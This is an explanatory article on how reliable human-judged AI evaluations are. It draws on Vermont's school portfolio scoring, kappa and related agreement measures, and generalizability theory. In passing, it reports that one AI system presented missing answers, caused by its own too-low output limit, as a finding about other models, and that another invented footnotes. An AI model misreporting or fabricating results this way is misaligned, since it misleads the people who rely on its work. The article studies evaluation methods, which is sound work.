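# The Reliability of Human-Judged, Open-Ended AI Evaluations, with Evidence from Performance Assessment in Schools

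## Human-judged evaluation in schools and in AI

Open-ended evaluation means testing with tasks that have no answer key, so a person must judge each response. AI developers and outside researchers increasingly rely on it. Experts grade finished work that an AI model has produced, such as a report or a chart. Other testers try to provoke a model into bad behavior, or question it freely and describe what they find. Schools went through something similar a generation earlier, when several American states set out around 1990 to judge students by essays, experiments and collections of classwork as well as by multiple-choice questions. Specialists call this performance assessment, in which people do a substantial task and raters score it. Researchers measured how trustworthy the scores were, and their findings bear on AI because in both settings a score depends on who judged the performance, on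 what task, and when, as well as on the performance itself.

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, ran an evaluation of this kind in October 2026 to test whether AI systems (models together with their settings and tools) could do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the set-up in *The Epoch Brief*. Six systems each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each system had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire would get, one attempt per task, and no human help. Epoch graded the output against a rubric, a set of written criteria, and held it to the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65%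 of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% on a task would have meant that Epoch could hand that task over to the system.

It takes an expert to spot failures like these. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but still drew a far too cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer produced a clean and simple one.

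Epoch's choice of rater (the person who scores a response), tasks and rubric could have affected this verdict. A rater who had run fewer experiments could have missed the text limit and credited Astra with a discovery. The systems did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment, so a different mix of tasks would have moved the average. Epoch did change the mix when it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. The 65% figure is based on a count of rubric items, and Hong and colleagues warn that the systems may have met the easier ones. A rubric that gave more weight to the hard items could have produced a lower figure from the same work.

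A system's performance can also vary from one attempt to the next, and a single attempt per task can't show by how much. An earlier trial at Epoch suggests that the variation can be large. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho asked AI agents to move an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. Claude struggled, and did worse after a restart. ChatGPT Atlas got stuck on one attempt working out which browser tabs were open, but on a later one it copied the main text and then invented the footnotes.

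Measurement specialists use the word facet for a feature of a measurement that could have been different, such as the rater, the task or the occasion.

### Expert grading, red-teaming and open-ended probes

Epoch's exercise is an example of expert-graded work, in which an AI system completes a job and experts in the field judge the result. Two widely cited benchmarks, OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, have experts compare the system's work with a human professional's. However, Brand and Burnham (2026) say in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that little is known about how the experts make these comparisons.

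In red-teaming, a tester tries to make a system behave badly to find its failures. Someone must then decide whether each attempt succeeded and how much the success matters. Epoch AI cites red-teaming as a precedent for its subjective approach because red-teamers often rate a model's risk by judgment. A red-teamer has more influence over the result than a grader does, because the red-teamer also writes the questions.

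In an open-ended probe, the tester investigates freely and chooses each question in light of earlier answers, so two probes may have different questions. Another of Ho's trials came close to this. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data behind an article Ho had already published, read the draft, and sent back about forty comments over two rounds, the second responding to what the first had produced. The comments fixed some problems, but new ones appeared, and Ho concluded that rewriting the piece from scratch would be easier. An editor with different priorities would have sent different comments and received a different draft, and might have kept it. The tester also decides when to stop. In the transcript of Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski discusses an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini had Anthropic's AI build a C compiler, a large and intricate program.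 Adamczewski's impression was that Carlini ended it largely on a gut feeling that progress had stalled, though a spending limit might also explain it.

Evaluators turned to human judgment partly because fixed-answer benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best systems score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Most new benchmarks now saturate within months, though a very good one may last a year or two. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that experts wrote and tested on one another, appeared at the end of 2023 and took about two years to saturate. Adamczewski's benchmark, MirrorCode, asks a system to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Many of the tasks made early in the project had saturated before the benchmark's release.

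Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch, thinks the pessimism about benchmarks is overdone, because a saturated benchmark still shows that systems can do the tasks it contains, and builders can always look for harder ones. That seems right, but it doesn't address the other reason for the shift, which is the limited range of tasks a benchmark can contain. According to Ho, benchmarks need to run automatically, quickly and often, which confines them to "clean", close-ended tasks. A program can check a number, but it can't easily assess whether a chart is cluttered or an experiment was worth running. Epoch's graders found the systems weakest in those areas.

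Human inspection also catches problems that a glance at the output misses. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attractive picture of a bathroom that GPT-5.5 made with an image generator. The picture supposedly showed a 3D model, but the actual model was crude and misshapen.

### The school movement for authentic tests

Hong and colleagues compare an AI model trained toward a benchmark with a high school student drilled for the SAT. School reformers made much the same complaint about standardized tests in the 1980s. The most widely read of them was Grant Wiggins, a researcher and consultant, who made the case in two 1989 articles: "A True Test" in the education journal *Phi Delta Kappan*, and "Teaching to the (Authentic) Test" in the April issue of *Educational Leadership*. Others were already discussing the idea. Fred Newmann, a colleague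 of Wiggins, had used the phrase "authentic" assessment in a 1988 pamphlet, and the April 1989 issue of *Educational Leadership*, listed in ASCD's *Redirecting Assessment*, also carried articles on authentic assessment in California and performance testing in Connecticut.

In *The Case for Authentic Assessment*, Wiggins (1990) argues that a multiple-choice item is a proxy. It shows whether a student can recognize or recall an answer, and the school then infers that the student can do the things it cares about, such as designing an experiment or revising an essay. He argues that the proxy also does harm, because students and teachers adapt to it. Students conclude that learning is cramming and that right answers matter more than reasons. Wiggins attributes this damage to the form of the test, so better-written items would not fix it. He proposes building tests out of tasks worth practicing.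 Teaching to the test would then be harmless, as it is in music, where everyone knows the recital program in advance.

People soon took "authentic" to mean practical or hands-on, a reading Wiggins rejected almost 25 years later in *What is “authentic assessment”?*. The 1989 definition was "representative challenges within a given discipline", which can include pure mathematics. Wiggins's favorite example asked students whether the Pythagorean theorem still holds if they replace the square on each side of the triangle with another figure, such as a rhombus. A performance can also be inauthentic if students build or perform something that nobody in the field would need to. Under Wiggins's criteria, an authentic assessment is also not "one-shot" and resembles a portfolio or a season of games. Current AI evaluations often don't meet this criterion. Epoch allowed a single attempt without help,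 and Brand and Burnham observe that in the benchmarks they reviewed, a system gets one prompt and delivers one set of outputs, with none of the back-and-forth of ordinary work.

Several states acted on these ideas. Wiggins lists California, Kentucky and Maryland among those with newly mandated performance or portfolio tests, and describes a new portfolio project in Vermont. The 1990 article grew out of materials Wiggins had prepared for the California Assessment Program. Cost was an obstacle, since scoring a judged task cost about $2, compared with one cent for a multiple-choice test. Wiggins suggested that states could reduce the cost by sampling, either giving each student only one of many writing prompts or scoring only some of the papers.

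No state had assessed students statewide with portfolios until Vermont did so in the 1991–92 school year, according to ASCD's *The Promise of Portfolios* (1993). Every student in grades 4 and 8 kept one portfolio in writing and another in mathematics. In writing, the student chose a "best piece", and raters judged it and the rest of the portfolio on five criteria, including purpose, organization and detail. In mathematics, students and teachers picked five to seven best pieces, which raters judged on four criteria for problem solving and three for communication. Teachers scored their own students' portfolios first, and trained outside raters then scored a sample from each class. All students also took the same timed test.

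Vermont wanted its portfolio assessment program to provide accurate information about students for use in policy, and to improve teaching. The second aim rested on a principle that Wiggins quotes from the researcher Lauren Resnick: "What you assess is what you get." The RAND Corporation's evaluation, *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1994), found that the program had promising effects on instruction but produced largely disappointing data about students.

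Wiggins recognized that the public might distrust judged scores, and replied that the New York Regents exams, the Advanced Placement program and writing tests in two dozen states had used human judges for years, with training, model papers, blind reading and audits as safeguards. These precautions are sensible, and AI evaluators could copy most of them, but almost all of them address errors by the rater. None corrects for the luck of which task a student gets, which later school studies found to be a large source of error. Wiggins also conceded that conventional tests are probably adequate "if our aim is merely to monitor performance". Most people who evaluate AI systems aim only to monitor performance, so they can't justify unreliable scores by pointing to better teaching.

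### Reliability and validity

Wiggins compared the inferences that schools draw from multiple-choice tests to using a written test alone to judge whether people can drive. The comparison helps separate two ideas that people often confuse when they discuss testing.

Suppose a learner driver scores 95% on a written test of the rules of the road, then scores 95% again a week later on a version with new questions. The test has high reliability, which is how consistent scores would be if someone repeated the measurement with other raters, tasks or occasions. Validity is how well the evidence supports the meaning and use that people give to a score, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. The 95% is probably valid if the licensing office takes it to mean that the learner knows the rules, but not if the office takes it to mean that the learner can drive. Giving the learner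 more versions of the written test would not fix this, because none of them would test driving.

A twenty-minute drive with an examiner tests the right skill, but a stricter examiner, a busier route or a wet afternoon might have turned a learner's pass into a fail. A realistic test isn't necessarily reliable. Agreement between examiners doesn't make it reliable either. A second examiner in the back seat might give exactly the same marks for the same drive, but that wouldn't show how the learner would have done on another route.

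Astra's pilot experiment is a small example of a reliable result that was misinterpreted. Anyone who reran it with the same text limit would probably find a similar share of missing answers. The limit caused that result, but Astra had attributed it to the models.

A larger example comes from SWE-bench Verified, for some time a standard test of AI programming. It gives a system a real problem from an open-source software project, then runs automated tests on the system's code. These tests apply the same checks to every system and involve no human opinion. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared the test results with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected about half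 of those that passed the tests, as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that automated tests can also be too strict, because a project's developers wrote them to check one particular change and other correct solutions may fail them.

The METR study is limited to code from AI systems of mid-2024 to late 2025, and unlike human developers, those systems had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The study also doesn't show that the maintainers' judgments were free of error, and METR had to adjust its estimate for noise in their decisions. Replacing automated tests with maintainers brings the score closer to what matters to a software project, but it also adds the maintainers' own inconsistency.

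Anyone who relies on an expert's verdict or a red-team finding therefore needs to know what another competent team would have concluded if it had repeated the evaluation. That team would test the same system for the same purpose, but would use its own raters, choose its own tasks and work on other days. Epoch's conclusion that no system was ready to take over the work would probably hold up, because the leaders met only 65% of the rubric. Its finding that Fable 5.1 and Astra were roughly level is much less likely to, because it rests on 11 tasks with one attempt at each. Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that once again none of the six met the standard for employees. But Epoch applied its own standard both times, so the repeat doesn't show how much a different set of graders would have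 changed the results.

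## What agreement between raters shows

The simplest way to check whether another grader would reach a different verdict is to have a second rater score the same work without seeing the first rater's scores. Researchers did this with student essays long before they did it with AI. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, compared 20 readers of 38 essays and found considerable agreement, with weak signs that the readers followed different schools of thought about good writing. The results were more worrying in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, where Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) compared the grades that many judges gave to the same papers and found that more than half of the variability came from random error or the readers' own preferences. Both findings can be right, because readers may broadly agree on which essays are better and still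 differ enough that a student's grade depends on who marks it.

### Five measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of responses to which two raters give the same score. It includes agreement by chance, so two people who label outputs "safe" or "harmful" by flipping coins will agree about half the time. It also doesn't measure the size of a disagreement, so a 1 against a 2 counts the same as a 1 against a 4.

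A correlation measures how closely two raters' scores rise and fall together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. School researchers often call this figure "rater reliability". It doesn't measure differences in harshness. If one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1, even though the raters never give an essay the same score.

Cohen's kappa starts from percent agreement and takes out the part that luck would produce:

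$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the proportion of responses on which the raters agree. $P_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each rater kept the same overall mix of scores but assigned them at random. It is calculated by multiplying the two raters' rates of using each score and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance. Ordinary kappa ignores the size of a disagreement, which is why Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1993), in *Can Portfolios Assess Student Performance and Influence Instruction?*, preferred correlations when they evaluated Vermont's program for RAND.

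Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement, as $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement researchers would expect if they shuffled everyone's scores together. Alpha can handle several raters and missing scores, and can treat a large gap between scores as worse than a small one. However, it summarizes a whole panel in one number, which doesn't show whether everyone disagrees a little or one rater disagrees with all the others.

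The intraclass correlation is the share of the spread in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than differences between raters scoring the same response. It has several versions. For the three essays above, the "consistency" version ignores the one-point gap in harshness and gives 1, while the "absolute agreement" version counts the gap as error and gives about 0.67. An intraclass correlation is hard to interpret unless the researcher names the version. The same raters will also get a lower figure from a set of similar responses than from a varied one.

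None of the five measures can show whether raters agree for a good reason. As Koretz and colleagues point out, two raters could agree because both score neat portfolios higher than messy ones.

### Agreement on rare events

The choice of measure matters most when one answer is much more common than the others, as it often is in safety testing. Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 outputs and each flags 20 as harmful, with 8 outputs flagged by both.

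| | Second rater flags | Second rater doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| First rater doesn't flag | 12 | 968 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The raters agree on 8 + 968 = 976 outputs, or 97.6%. But they would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08% of them by chance alone. Kappa is therefore (0.976 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.39.

The raters flagged 32 different outputs between them, but both flagged only 8 of these. If the first rater had worked alone, the evaluation would have missed 12 outputs that the second rater considered harmful. Percent agreement barely reflects this. The raters agreed on 97.6% of outputs, but a second rater who never flagged anything would have agreed with the first on 98%, with a kappa of 0.

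The two raters have some shared idea of harm, since if they had flagged at random, they would have less than one flag in common on average. A kappa of 0.39 is a reasonable measure of this agreement.

Real evaluations produce more extreme cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether 100 edited stories had changed in the intended way. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98, so they agreed on 98% of the stories, but kappa was 0. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people rated the quality of medical conversations. On one measure, 97.05% of their scores were identical, but kappa was −0.01 because nearly every conversation got the top score.

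Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some consider it a flaw in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* summarizes the main objection, which is that if nearly everything really is harmless, two experts who correctly recognize this have their agreement counted as chance. Another coefficient, AC1, is based on a different assumption about guessing and stays close to percent agreement when one category is much more common than the other, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows. For the 1,000 outputs above, AC1 would be about 0.98, so an evaluator could report either a kappa of 0.39 or an AC1 of 0.98 from the same flags.

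The complaint is fair, but a low kappa can still reflect real disagreement about the rare cases. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested how well machine graders, AI models that score responses in place of people, spot rule-breaking by coding agents. Gemini-3-Flash matched human annotators closely on improper file reading, with a kappa of 0.85. On two rarer kinds of violation its kappas were −0.01 and −0.02, which the paper attributes largely to the paradox. Rarity explains why percent agreement could be high at the same time. But when violations are rare, a kappa at or below zero also means that the grader and the humans flagged almost none of the same cases, and the purpose of the evaluation was to find those cases. With so few violations, the result can't show whether the grader is bad at spotting them or did badly by chance.

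One response is to publish several measures, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does with alpha, kappa and percent agreement for a group of machine graders. The table of counts is even more useful, because readers can calculate any of the coefficients from it and see how many flags the raters shared.

### Vermont's portfolio scores

Vermont had these problems statewide. Its raters scored each criterion in writing and mathematics on a 4-point scale. The state kept the scores for each criterion separate so that teachers could see what their students needed to work on. In writing, RAND compared the classroom teacher's scores with those of an outside rater, who was also a Vermont teacher. In mathematics, it compared two outside raters' scores. For the first year, 1991–92, RAND analyzed second scores for 2,653 writing portfolios and 1,147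 mathematics portfolios.

*The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues, 1993) reports that the correlation between raters' portfolio scores averaged only 0.33 to 0.43, depending on the subject and grade. On the state's standardized writing test, in which all students in a grade answered the same question, the correlation was 0.75 in fourth grade and 0.67 in eighth. All of these figures are for scores on single criteria, so the comparison is fair. A correlation of 0.35 means that one rater's scores predict only about 12% of the variance in the other's.

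Teachers showed little favoritism, scoring their own students' writing at most 0.04 points higher than outside raters did when RAND averaged across the criteria. The two groups gave similar scores overall but often disagreed about which portfolios were good. For example, raters agreed on the "details" score for 45% of fourth graders' best pieces, when chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly a third. That corresponds to a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

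Agreement was much higher on one mathematics criterion, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance. The criterion covered whether students went beyond their solution to draw out its wider meaning. Two raters gave the same score to 89% of eighth graders, although the correlation between their scores was only 0.35. The first rater had given 92% of the students the lowest score, 1, so pairing the scores at random would have produced 85% agreement. Koretz and colleagues compare this to a dartboard with a bull's-eye so large that almost every dart hits it, regardless of the thrower's aim.

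Some results were still good enough to publish. Random errors in individual scores largely cancel out over thousands of students, so statewide averages were fairly precise. On one fourth-grade mathematics criterion the average was 1.7 out of 4, give or take 0.05. However, averaging wouldn't remove an error that all the raters shared. The figures also covered only participating districts, which did not include Burlington.

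The state couldn't safely publish the percentage of students at each score, even for Vermont as a whole. Random errors raise some students' scores and lower others', which spreads the scores out, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. On "understanding of task", 17% of fourth graders received a 2, but Koretz and colleagues estimated that only about 8% would have with reliable scoring. School averages were also too uncertain, mainly because many Vermont schools are small. *RAND Study Finds Serious Problems in Vt. Portfolio Program* (Rothman, 1992) reported that the state had dropped its plan to publish results for groups of districts and would release only statewide figures.

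### The second year

For 1992–93 the state brought the raters together at one site for five days. Twice a day they scored sample pieces that already had agreed scores and discussed their differences. Koretz, Klein and colleagues (1993), in *The Reliability of Vermont Portfolio Scores in the 1992-93 School Year*, found a clear improvement in mathematics and very little in writing. The table gives the correlations between raters.

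| Type of score | Grade 4, 1992 | Grade 4, 1993 | Grade 8, 1992 | Grade 8, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, single criterion | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics, total | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Writing, single criterion | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Writing, total | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Totals are more reliable than single criteria because they combine more judgments, so only figures in the same row of the table can be compared fairly. The first-year average of 0.33 for mathematics doesn't appear in the table because it came from the state's formula for combining a student's pieces. Simple averaging raises it to 0.42 in fourth grade and 0.38 in eighth. Comparing 0.33 with the second year's 0.79 would greatly overstate the progress.

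Newspaper readers could easily have overestimated how much rater agreement improved on Vermont's writing assessment. In *Education Week*, Rothman reported first-year figures of 0.28 to 0.57 for single criteria. A year later, Viadero (1993), in *RAND Urges Overhaul in Vt.'s Pioneering Writing Test*, reported 0.56 and 0.63 for total scores. Viadero correctly described the improvement as slight, but it looks large if readers compare the figures for total scores with the earlier ones for single criteria.

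The mathematics raters now agreed well enough for the state to publish average total scores for groups of districts, but those averages were of little use. In fourth grade, 48 of the 58 groups scored within 0.1 points of the state average. For writing, Koretz and colleagues again advised publishing only a statewide average. The state released results for both subjects by district group anyway.

### Why Vermont's raters disagreed

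Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1994), in *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program*, suggested four causes: general impressions that influenced all of a rater's scores for a portfolio, raters' personal interpretations of the criteria, the criteria themselves, and the huge variety of student work.

There is good evidence for the first two. In the first year, a rater's score on one fourth-grade writing criterion predicted about 32% of the variance in the same rater's score on a different criterion, but only 12% of the variance in another rater's score on the same criterion. In the second year, raters rescored some portfolios two days later. For fourth-grade writing totals, their new scores correlated 0.83 with their own earlier ones, compared with 0.56 between different raters. If tiredness or carelessness had caused most of the disagreement, raters would have been just as inconsistent with themselves.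 Some raters may have remembered their first scores, but a few told RAND that they recognized the portfolios but didn't remember the scores.

The criteria were also confusing. The writing scale defined its points by how often a student did something, but many of its descriptions were about quality. Mathematics raters had to keep 28 scale points in mind. Training sometimes made matters worse. RAND heard that many writing teachers had learned that coming within one point was "close enough".

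The variety of student work probably lowered agreement a great deal. RAND found about 80 different tasks in 57 eighth-grade mathematics portfolios from three schools, and only two of the tasks appeared in more than one school. Raters therefore could not practice on the tasks they would be scoring. The standardized writing test used the same five criteria as the portfolios and got much better agreement, which suggests that the criteria weren't the main problem. But a contractor hired separate raters for that test, so better training could also explain some of the gap. The mathematics results also suggest that training mattered, because agreement rose while students and teachers still chose their own tasks.

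### Defenders and critics

The program's defenders mostly pointed to its effects on teaching. Richard Mills, Vermont's education commissioner, told Rothman that teachers saw curriculum, assessment and instruction changing for the better, and the state board asked to double the program's budget. Principals supported it too. Nearly half of those RAND interviewed in 1992 had extended portfolios beyond the required grades and subjects, and more than 70% had by 1993. But 59% opposed using portfolios to compare schools, so we can learn little about the scores from their support for portfolios as a teaching tool.

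Daniel Koretz, who led the RAND evaluation, replied bluntly, "If you’re not rating reliably, you’re not rating." He and his colleagues also suspected that the scoring problem could weaken the teaching benefits. The raters were teachers, so if they disagreed about what good work looked like, their students would get inconsistent feedback.

In the second year, Mills defended the scores, telling Viadero that even in writing, the disagreement was only one point in 90% of cases. This is a weak defense because on a 4-point scale, raters will often score within one point of each other by chance. In RAND's first-year figures for the "details" criterion, raters came that close on 92% of pieces, but they would have done so on about 83% if they had assigned the same mix of scores at random.

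The harshest criticism came from Berger, a Vermont middle school English teacher. In *‘Leading the Nation’--Where?*, Berger mocked the idea that raters could reliably tell "explicit" details from merely "elaborated" ones, or errors that "may distract the reader" from errors that "interfere with understanding". Berger was happy for teachers to keep portfolios in class but wanted the state to stop scoring them. By then, the state had brought back standardized tests alongside the portfolios. RAND's results for writing support much of Berger's criticism. But Berger quotes RAND as calling the later improvements "slight" and "trivial", which doesn't fit the gains in mathematics.

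### A sycophancy audit that corrected its own figures

Agreement figures can easily mislead, as one AI evaluation shows. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, in 8,830 responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini. A machine grader scored every response, and five people scored 73 of them as a check.

The first version of the paper reported a kappa of 0.71 among the three main raters, using Fleiss' version of the measure, which handles more than two raters. Keough has withdrawn that figure because it can't be reproduced from the data. It seems to have come from an early draft that covered 18 responses and left out a fourth rater "who agreed with no one". Leaving out a dissenting rater nearly always raises agreement, but it discards the best available evidence of how another rater might have judged the responses.

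The corrected figures are much lower. On a yes-or-no verdict, kappa between pairs of raters averages 0.58. This average excludes one of the ten pairs, for which Keough treats kappa as undefined because one rater gave the same label to all 18 shared responses. Counting that pair as zero lowers the average to 0.52. The lower figure is probably better, because when only one rater never varies, observed agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is exactly 0. Kappa would be undefined only if the other rater had also given every response that same label.

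On the 1–5 scale for how sycophantic a response was, average kappa falls to 0.21. Some of that drop may come from the finer scale, since ordinary kappa counts a 2 against a 3 as a complete disagreement. Still, the raters agreed least on degrees of sycophancy, which the audit's main argument depends on. Keough also gives a kappa of 0.54 for the two main raters on 50 shared responses, and 0.31 for all five raters on the responses that everyone scored. Even these numbers may overstate agreement, because Keough was one of the five raters and three others were family members, who might well agree more than strangers would.

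The machine grader appeared to do better, but the panel found only 9 of the 73 responses sycophantic, which is too few to be sure. The grader matched the panel's combined verdict on 95.89% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.78 (plausible range 0.42 to 1.00). A grader that passed every response would have matched the panel on 88%, and the machine grader missed 3 of the 9 sycophantic ones. Its scores for how sycophantic each response was had a correlation of only 0.23 with the panel's average ratings.

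## How generalizability theory divides error among its sources

The agreement figures for Vermont and for Keough's audit compare raters who scored the same work. We can't tell from them whether other tasks would have changed the verdict, or whether more of the error comes from tasks or from raters. Generalizability theory, a statistical method that grew out of educational testing, measures both kinds of error on one scale.

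Generalizability theory extends classical test theory, which splits a score into a "true" score and a single random error. Researchers who used the classical theory measured one kind of inconsistency at a time, for example by giving a test twice to see whether the scores were stable, or by checking whether its questions gave consistent results. In *My current thoughts on coefficient alpha and successor procedures*, Cronbach and Shavelson (2004) look back on one of the best-known formulas of this kind, which Lee Cronbach published in 1951 as "coefficient alpha". Cronbach had imagined companion coefficients for other kinds of consistency, such as consistency across occasions, but never wrote the papers on them. By the time he and his colleagues had a theory that covered several sources of error at once, they were no longer mainly interested in coefficients.

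Separate coefficients can be badly misleading, as Shavelson (1991) shows with invented data in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*. Five soldiers load a revolver, clear a stoppage and unload it, on two occasions and at two test stations, while four observers time them. The correlation between the two occasions is 0.97, and the reliability based on consistency across tasks is 0.99. But both calculations average over the observers, which hides their disagreement about which soldiers were faster. In practice, the military usually tested people once, with one observer. Shavelson's figures imply a reliability of only about 0.41 for one observer's timing of one task on one occasion.

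### A score as a sample

Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out the theory in their 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. They treated a person's score as one sample from all the scores the person could have received with other acceptable raters, tasks and occasions. The average of all those scores is the "universe score", and error is the difference between that average and the score the person actually received. They called it a "universe score" rather than a "true score" because people may want to generalize to different sets of raters and tasks, and each set has its own average.

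A researcher has to decide which raters and tasks are acceptable. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, imagines one researcher who would accept any college instructor with a PhD in English as a rater of essays, and another who wants the judgments of high school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but the first researcher's results may be of little interest to the second. Similarly, Epoch's scores generalize at best to other people who could apply its standard for employees. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, also treat the method of testing, such as a live experiment or a computer simulation, as something that could have been different.

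The evaluator also has to decide what the scores should distinguish. In schools this is usually students, and in most AI evaluations it should be systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that some earlier applications of the theory to language models were set up to distinguish test items instead. That can show whether the items are labeled well, but not whether the benchmark distinguishes systems. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), AI models are the measuring instruments, so the differences between them, which most AI evaluations aim to measure, count as error.

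### Seven sources of variation

Suppose every system attempts every task and every rater scores every response. This is a crossed design. The score that rater $r$ gives to system $s$ on task $t$ is

$$X_{str} = \mu + \nu_s + \nu_t + \nu_r + \nu_{st} + \nu_{sr} + \nu_{tr} + \nu_{str,e}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and each $\nu$ is an effect that raises or lowers the score. For example, $\nu_t$ is positive for an easy task and negative for a hard one. These effects are uncorrelated in the model, so the variance of single scores is the sum of seven variance components. The table gives invented values for an evaluation in which raters mark each task out of 20.

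| Component | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Systems, $\sigma^2(s)$ | Differences between the systems' universe scores | 4 |
| Tasks, $\sigma^2(t)$ | Differences in the average difficulty of tasks | 6 |
| Raters, $\sigma^2(r)$ | Differences in the average severity of raters | 2 |
| Systems × tasks, $\sigma^2(st)$ | How much the systems' relative standing changes from task to task | 12 |
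| Systems × raters, $\sigma^2(sr)$ | How much the systems' relative standing changes from rater to rater | 1 |
| Tasks × raters, $\sigma^2(tr)$ | How much raters differ about which tasks were done well overall | 0 |
| Residual, $\sigma^2(str,e)$ | The three-way combination, plus all other error | 8 |

The components add up to 33, and real differences between systems account for only 4 of that. A single rater's score on a single task would therefore be mostly noise.

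The largest component, systems × tasks, arises because one system may be better at data analysis and another at design. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) reports that the equivalent component for students is large in almost all published performance assessments. If each system gets only one attempt per task, this component also includes chance variation between attempts, because all the raters score the same output.

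The residual is a mixture because each combination of system, task and rater has only one score. A rater may have had a particular reason to dislike one system's answer to one task, or may just have been careless, and one score isn't enough to tell which. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't separate the two. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, analyzed 14,400 scores and still could not separate them. Evaluators can do so by scoring each combination more than once, and the model in *Ask Which, Not How Good* includes a term for such repeats.

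### Ranking systems and comparing them with a threshold

Researchers estimate the components in a generalizability study. They can then do a decision study, which calculates how reliable an average score would be with other numbers of tasks and raters. Averaging over $n_t$ tasks divides every component that involves tasks by $n_t$, and averaging over $n_r$ raters divides every component that involves raters by $n_r$, so components that involve both are divided by $n_t n_r$.

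Which components count as error depends on the decision. Ranking the systems is a relative decision. If the evaluator happens to choose hard tasks or severe raters, every system's score falls by the same amount and the order doesn't change. Only the combinations that involve systems can upset the ranking:

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2(st)}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2(sr)}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2(str,e)}{n_t n_r}$$

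The relative coefficient, usually called the generalizability coefficient, is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2(s)}{\sigma^2(s) + \sigma^2(\delta)}$$

With ten tasks and two raters, the error variance is 12/10 + 1/2 + 8/20 = 2.1, and the coefficient is 4/(4 + 2.1), or about 0.66.

Comparing a system with a fixed threshold is an absolute decision. Epoch made one when it asked whether each system met its standard for employees. A system near the threshold could fail because the tasks were unusually hard or the raters unusually severe, so these differences now count as error too:

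$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2(t)}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2(r)}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2(tr)}{n_t n_r}$$

The absolute coefficient, or index of dependability, is

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2(s)}{\sigma^2(s) + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

For the same ten tasks and two raters, the extra terms add 6/10 + 2/2 + 0 = 1.6, which raises the error variance to 3.7 and lowers the coefficient to about 0.52. An evaluation can therefore be fairly good for ranking systems but poor for deciding which of them pass.

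The table shows what happens if the evaluator adds tasks or raters.

| Tasks | Raters | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The second and third designs both need 80 scores per system, but the extra tasks make rankings much more reliable than the extra raters do, because the systems × tasks interaction is the largest source of error. The two designs are almost equally good for comparing systems with a threshold, because the extra raters also average out differences in rater severity.

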